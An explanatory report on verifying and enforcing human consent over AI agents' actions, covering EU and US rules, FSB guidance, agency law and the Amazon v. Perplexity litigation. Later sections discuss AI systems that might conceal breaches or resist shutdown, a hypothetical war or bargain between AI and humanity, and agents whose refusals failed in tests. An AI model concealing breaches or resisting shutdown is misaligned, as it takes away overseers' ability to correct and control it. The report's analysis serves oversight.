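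A regulator concerned with actions would do better to combine several kinds of evidence. The gate should hold the only credentials for the bank account and the mailbox, and attestation should show that nobody has altered the gate. The gate should keep its log as a hash chain and send her the codes every day. She should compare the log with the bank's and the mail provider's records. This would give her good evidence about the accounts she knows of but almost none about any others. A company would probably accept such a system as a condition of a license, but a state that runs agents for its armed forces probably would not. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

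### What exists so far

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centers, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They thought external devices might take as little as several months to design and install, far less time than building new features into chips.

By late 2026, the work had reached the pilot stage. Kimpson had tested his sensor on a real chip. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a system that records the network traffic of a rack of H200 chips and recomputes some of the work to check that the results match. It also says that a startup called Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes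 its failures as well as its successes, which should make its results more trustworthy than a company's own claims. According to the RAND paper, AISI worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in an earlier pilot to run safety tests using confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data hidden even while a program is using it.

Amodo also reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. It argues that such tools would let the United States and China slow down together without trusting each other, but it names no agreement between the two countries that provides for them. The company wants governments to say which claims they most need to check. Its examples are that a group of chips is not training a model, that a company is using a model that passed certain tests,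 and that a training run follows an agreed plan. Confirming all three would not show whether an agent had sent an email without permission.

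## What do present rules require, and who answers for a breach?

A regulator can punish someone for an agent's unapproved action only if a rule required approval. At the end of 2026, few AI-specific rules require it. Most call for companies to ensure that a person can monitor a system and stop it, and some of the most detailed are not binding. When an agent exceeds its authority, any legal responsibility falls on the person or company behind it.

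### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override their output and stop them. But the article doesn't require anyone to approve each action beforehand, so a system that acts first and lets a person intervene afterwards may comply.

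The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station's cameras with a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. These are among the main uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

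Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 5 contains a permission requirement that has been in force since February 2025. Police may use live biometric identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and they need prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

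For an agent that pays bills, EU payment law may matter more than AI law. When a customer pays online, her bank must usually obtain an authentication code valid only for that amount and payee. If either changes, the code no longer works. The rule has exceptions for small payments and for payees the customer has listed as trusted.

### Weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each target, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The commander's consent is more like a grant of permission for an operation within limits of time and place. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or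 get further input from its operator.

The directive requires senior officials to review and approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. These rules bind the department's staff, but the department can rewrite them without outside consent.

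On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is a political statement, with no definitions, inspections or penalties. It does not specify how far an AI system may influence the decision, for example by generating an attack warning when a president has only minutes to respond.

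### Official guidance

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government published in January 2026, is more specific about agents. It recommends that organizations limit what an agent can reach and choose checkpoints where a person must approve its actions, such as before a payment or the permanent deletion of data. It also recommends that they check that this oversight works. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's laws still apply to whatever the agent does.

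The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final guidance for banks and other financial firms on October 15, 2026. The FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that oversight should depend on the task's importance and risk, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The June draft gave the example of requiring approval for transactions above a threshold, as Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported.

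The FSB's draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this suggestion and warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change was sensible because controls on staff partly rely on people having a salary and a reputation to lose. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the report also notes that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm would therefore have to review its triggers whenever it gave an agent a new tool.

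None of this is binding. The consultation draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes itself as a menu and says it is not intended to set an international standard. But Khaleej Times cites a survey in which 52% of financial respondents were already using or piloting agents, and these firms answer to supervisors. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision, so a bank that ignored them might have to explain why.

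| Rule | Consent it calls for | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A court or independent authority authorizes police use of live biometric identification | Law since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials approve some weapons before development and again before use | Binds the department, which can change it |
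| US and Chinese statements, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Singapore's framework | A person approves at checkpoints the organization chooses | Voluntary |
| FSB guidance | A person approves when the firm's own triggers apply | Voluntary, though supervisors may use it |

### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency determines when one person's act binds another. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, limits the role to persons and describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rules for human agents are still the natural starting point.

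An agent has actual authority, which corresponds to a grant, if the principal (the person he acts for) has led him to reasonably believe that he may do the act. He has apparent authority if the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe the same thing, even if she privately told him he may not do it. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. The act then has the same effect as if she had authorized it from the start.

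Suppose the dental practice lets a human assistant sign supply contracts worth up to $500 in total. He signs a one-year contract for gloves at $500 a month because no single payment exceeds the limit. The contract is worth $6,000, so he had no actual authority to sign it. The practice may still have to honor it, depending on what else happened.

| What else happened | Must the practice honor the contract? | Reason |
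|---|---|---|
| The practice had honored three similar contracts he signed with this supplier | Yes | Its conduct gave him apparent authority |
| The practice had told the supplier about the $500 limit | No | The supplier couldn't reasonably believe he had authority |
| The supplier had only the assistant's word | Probably not | Nothing the practice did supported his claim |
| The manager read the contract and went on accepting deliveries | Yes | She ratified it |

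If the manager ratifies, she must accept the whole contract. She can't keep a discounted first delivery and reject the other eleven.

### When the signer is a program

If an AI agent signed the contract, an American court could treat the program as a tool and the signature as the practice's own act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, recognizes contracts that programs form even if no person reviewed the terms. Under this approach, the practice's private limit doesn't help it unless the supplier knew or should have known about the limit. The court could instead apply the rules of agency by analogy.

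The two approaches probably lead to the same result except in the third row, where the supplier had dealt only with the agent. There, the practice probably has to honor the contract if the program is a tool, but probably doesn't if agency rules apply. American law has no settled answer. The tool approach seems fairer for an ordinary order, because the practice chose to let a program sign and could have put a gate before the signature. It is less fair if the order is so large that any supplier would suspect a mistake.

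In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the deals, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were valid. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew, because the programs did only what he had written them to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer can't predict which contracts it will make.

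Companies can't avoid liability by blaming the program. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

A human assistant who claims authority he lacks may have to compensate the supplier. The supplier can't recover anything from a program, so the loss falls on the supplier or the practice, unless one of them has a claim against the developer. The practice can protect itself by keeping the signing credential in its gate and telling suppliers about the limit in advance.

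### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent sent to a shop's website may also need consent from both the customer, who controls the account, and the shop, which controls the computers, and the two may disagree. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon objected and sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

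To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website could revoke a company's access even though users had shared their passwords with the company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

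In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site while the case continued. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reported that stays pending the appeal kept the order from taking effect.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on August 4, concluding that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the software's design was decisive. The browser on the customer's device exchanges data with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's. The court didn't decide whether a customer's consent outweighs a website's refusal.

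Amazon argued that these instructions made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the assistant couldn't be the intruder either. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution.

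In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but stresses how narrow it is. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might have a claim against the customer if she is the one accessing the site. He also expects courts to examine how much help a provider gives, with no clear line at which the provider becomes responsible.

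On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon then amended its lawsuit and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon's would undercut the reasoning in the August ruling.

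At a hearing on November 20, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the problem that the assistant is not a person. By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There has been no trial, so whose permission counts remains open.

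The August ruling is a reasonable reading of an anti-hacking law, but it makes liability depend on technical details that customers never see. An agent that works in a remote browser on its developer's servers might get a different legal result for the same purchase. Websites can also block agents without waiting for a court, and in September Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

### Penalties on operators

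Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the high-risk rules, including those on human oversight, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. As in merger control, a company might budget for the fine instead of complying. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market.

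Financial regulators have punished a firm for having a weak gate. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers to have automatic checks that hold back orders above preset limits. It fined Knight $12 million and made the firm hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight already had good reason to be careful, since its own losses were nearly 40 times the fine, but a fine matters more when the harm falls on outsiders.

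Losing a license can harm a company far more than a fine. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid two federal penalties totaling $2 million, but the suspension had already halted its driverless service in the state. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators can use this penalty only where operators need a license, and most businesses don't need one to use AI agents.

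Victims can also sue. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software sold from December 9, 2026, even if they weren't at fault. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but it wouldn't compensate the dental practice for an unwanted glove contract.

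### Can an AI system be deterred?

None of these penalties falls on the program, which has no money or license to lose. Shutting it down mainly harms its operator. A developer can retrain a model that broke a rule, but this changes how the model tends to behave without having deterred the breach. A threat in the agent's instructions is just another instruction, and agents sometimes don't follow instructions on difficult tasks.

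A more capable system that pursued long-term goals might respond to threats, since it couldn't achieve those goals after a shutdown. But it would also have a reason to conceal its breaches or resist shutdown. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving such systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose and a reason to cooperate. The danger is that this would also give resources to a system whose goals conflict with ours.

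### Bargains that neither side can trust

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether humans could instead make a lasting bargain with AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He uses a standard model in which war destroys resources, so both sides do better by agreeing on how to divide them.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units. If they go to war, each has a 50% chance of winning all of them, and each will lose 10 units by fighting. Each can expect 40 from war, so both prefer any division that gives them more than 40. If each wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60, and no deal is possible. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems may analyze information differently from humans.

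A change in power can prevent a deal even if both sides have accurate information. If the AI systems' chance of winning will rise to 80% next year, they will then expect 70 from a war and demand at least that much, leaving humans at most 30. Humans can expect 40 by fighting now, so a promise to divide the resources equally won't reassure them unless something will hold the AI systems to it later. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, perhaps in sudden jumps, which makes this problem worse.

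He adds that enemies often limit a war by sparing something both have, such as cities or civilians, but AI systems may have neither. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and letting AI systems hold territory or take part in democratic institutions.

The argument is useful as a warning against relying on promises, but it applies to few systems, if any, that exist today. Companies can copy, retrain and switch off their models, which no state can do to a rival. Goldstein also sets aside AI systems far stronger than humans, since they would have little reason to bargain. If capabilities grow as fast as he fears, bargaining could make sense for only a short time. Capping that growth would require an agreement among human governments, which also have commitment problems.

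### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states bind their AI agents to treaties instead of bargaining with the agents. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, if two states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, each state's agents would refuse an order to attack the other's grid. The hope is that states could then trust one another with less intrusive inspections, because the agents would keep the agreement.

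The agent, as defined, applies a ban and doesn't ask anyone for permission. States could turn the ban into a permission rule by having the agent refuse unless it receives the other state's signed consent.

The article's claims depend on solving several technical and legal problems. The agent would have to interpret the treaty, either under the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or with guidance from a special tribunal. Interpretation can be hard even for experienced judges, as the split ruling on Austria's customs union showed. The article also argues that states should be legally responsible for what their agents do, so that a government couldn't blame its software.

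An agent's refusal still depends on its disposition, which failed often enough in AISI's tests to make this a serious objection. A government could also deceive the agent, perhaps by telling it that a foreign power grid is a training simulation. Or it could show inspectors the treaty-following agent and secretly use another. Attestation could help with declared computers but not hidden ones. The proposal would therefore add to verification more than replace it, though it could still prevent breaches a government didn't intend.

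### Who remains outside the rules

Voluntary promises usually leave the decision with the company that made them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, needs nobody's consent to proceed and faces no set penalty for breaking the pledge. A regulator or a large customer could make such a promise enforceable by writing it into a license or a contract.

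The AI-specific rules mostly do not cover private individuals. The AI Act's duties for users exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and the guidance from Singapore and the FSB addresses organizations. Someone who runs an openly available model at home can give it her passwords without putting any gate on its actions. Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking still apply to her, but a victim may not be able to trace her, and she may have too little money to pay for the damage.

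Consent rules are also harder to apply across borders, because an agent's user, the company that hosts its model and the computer it affects may be in three countries with different rules. The AI Act covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, but collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no assets there. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not require a member state to get outside consent for what its military AI agents do.
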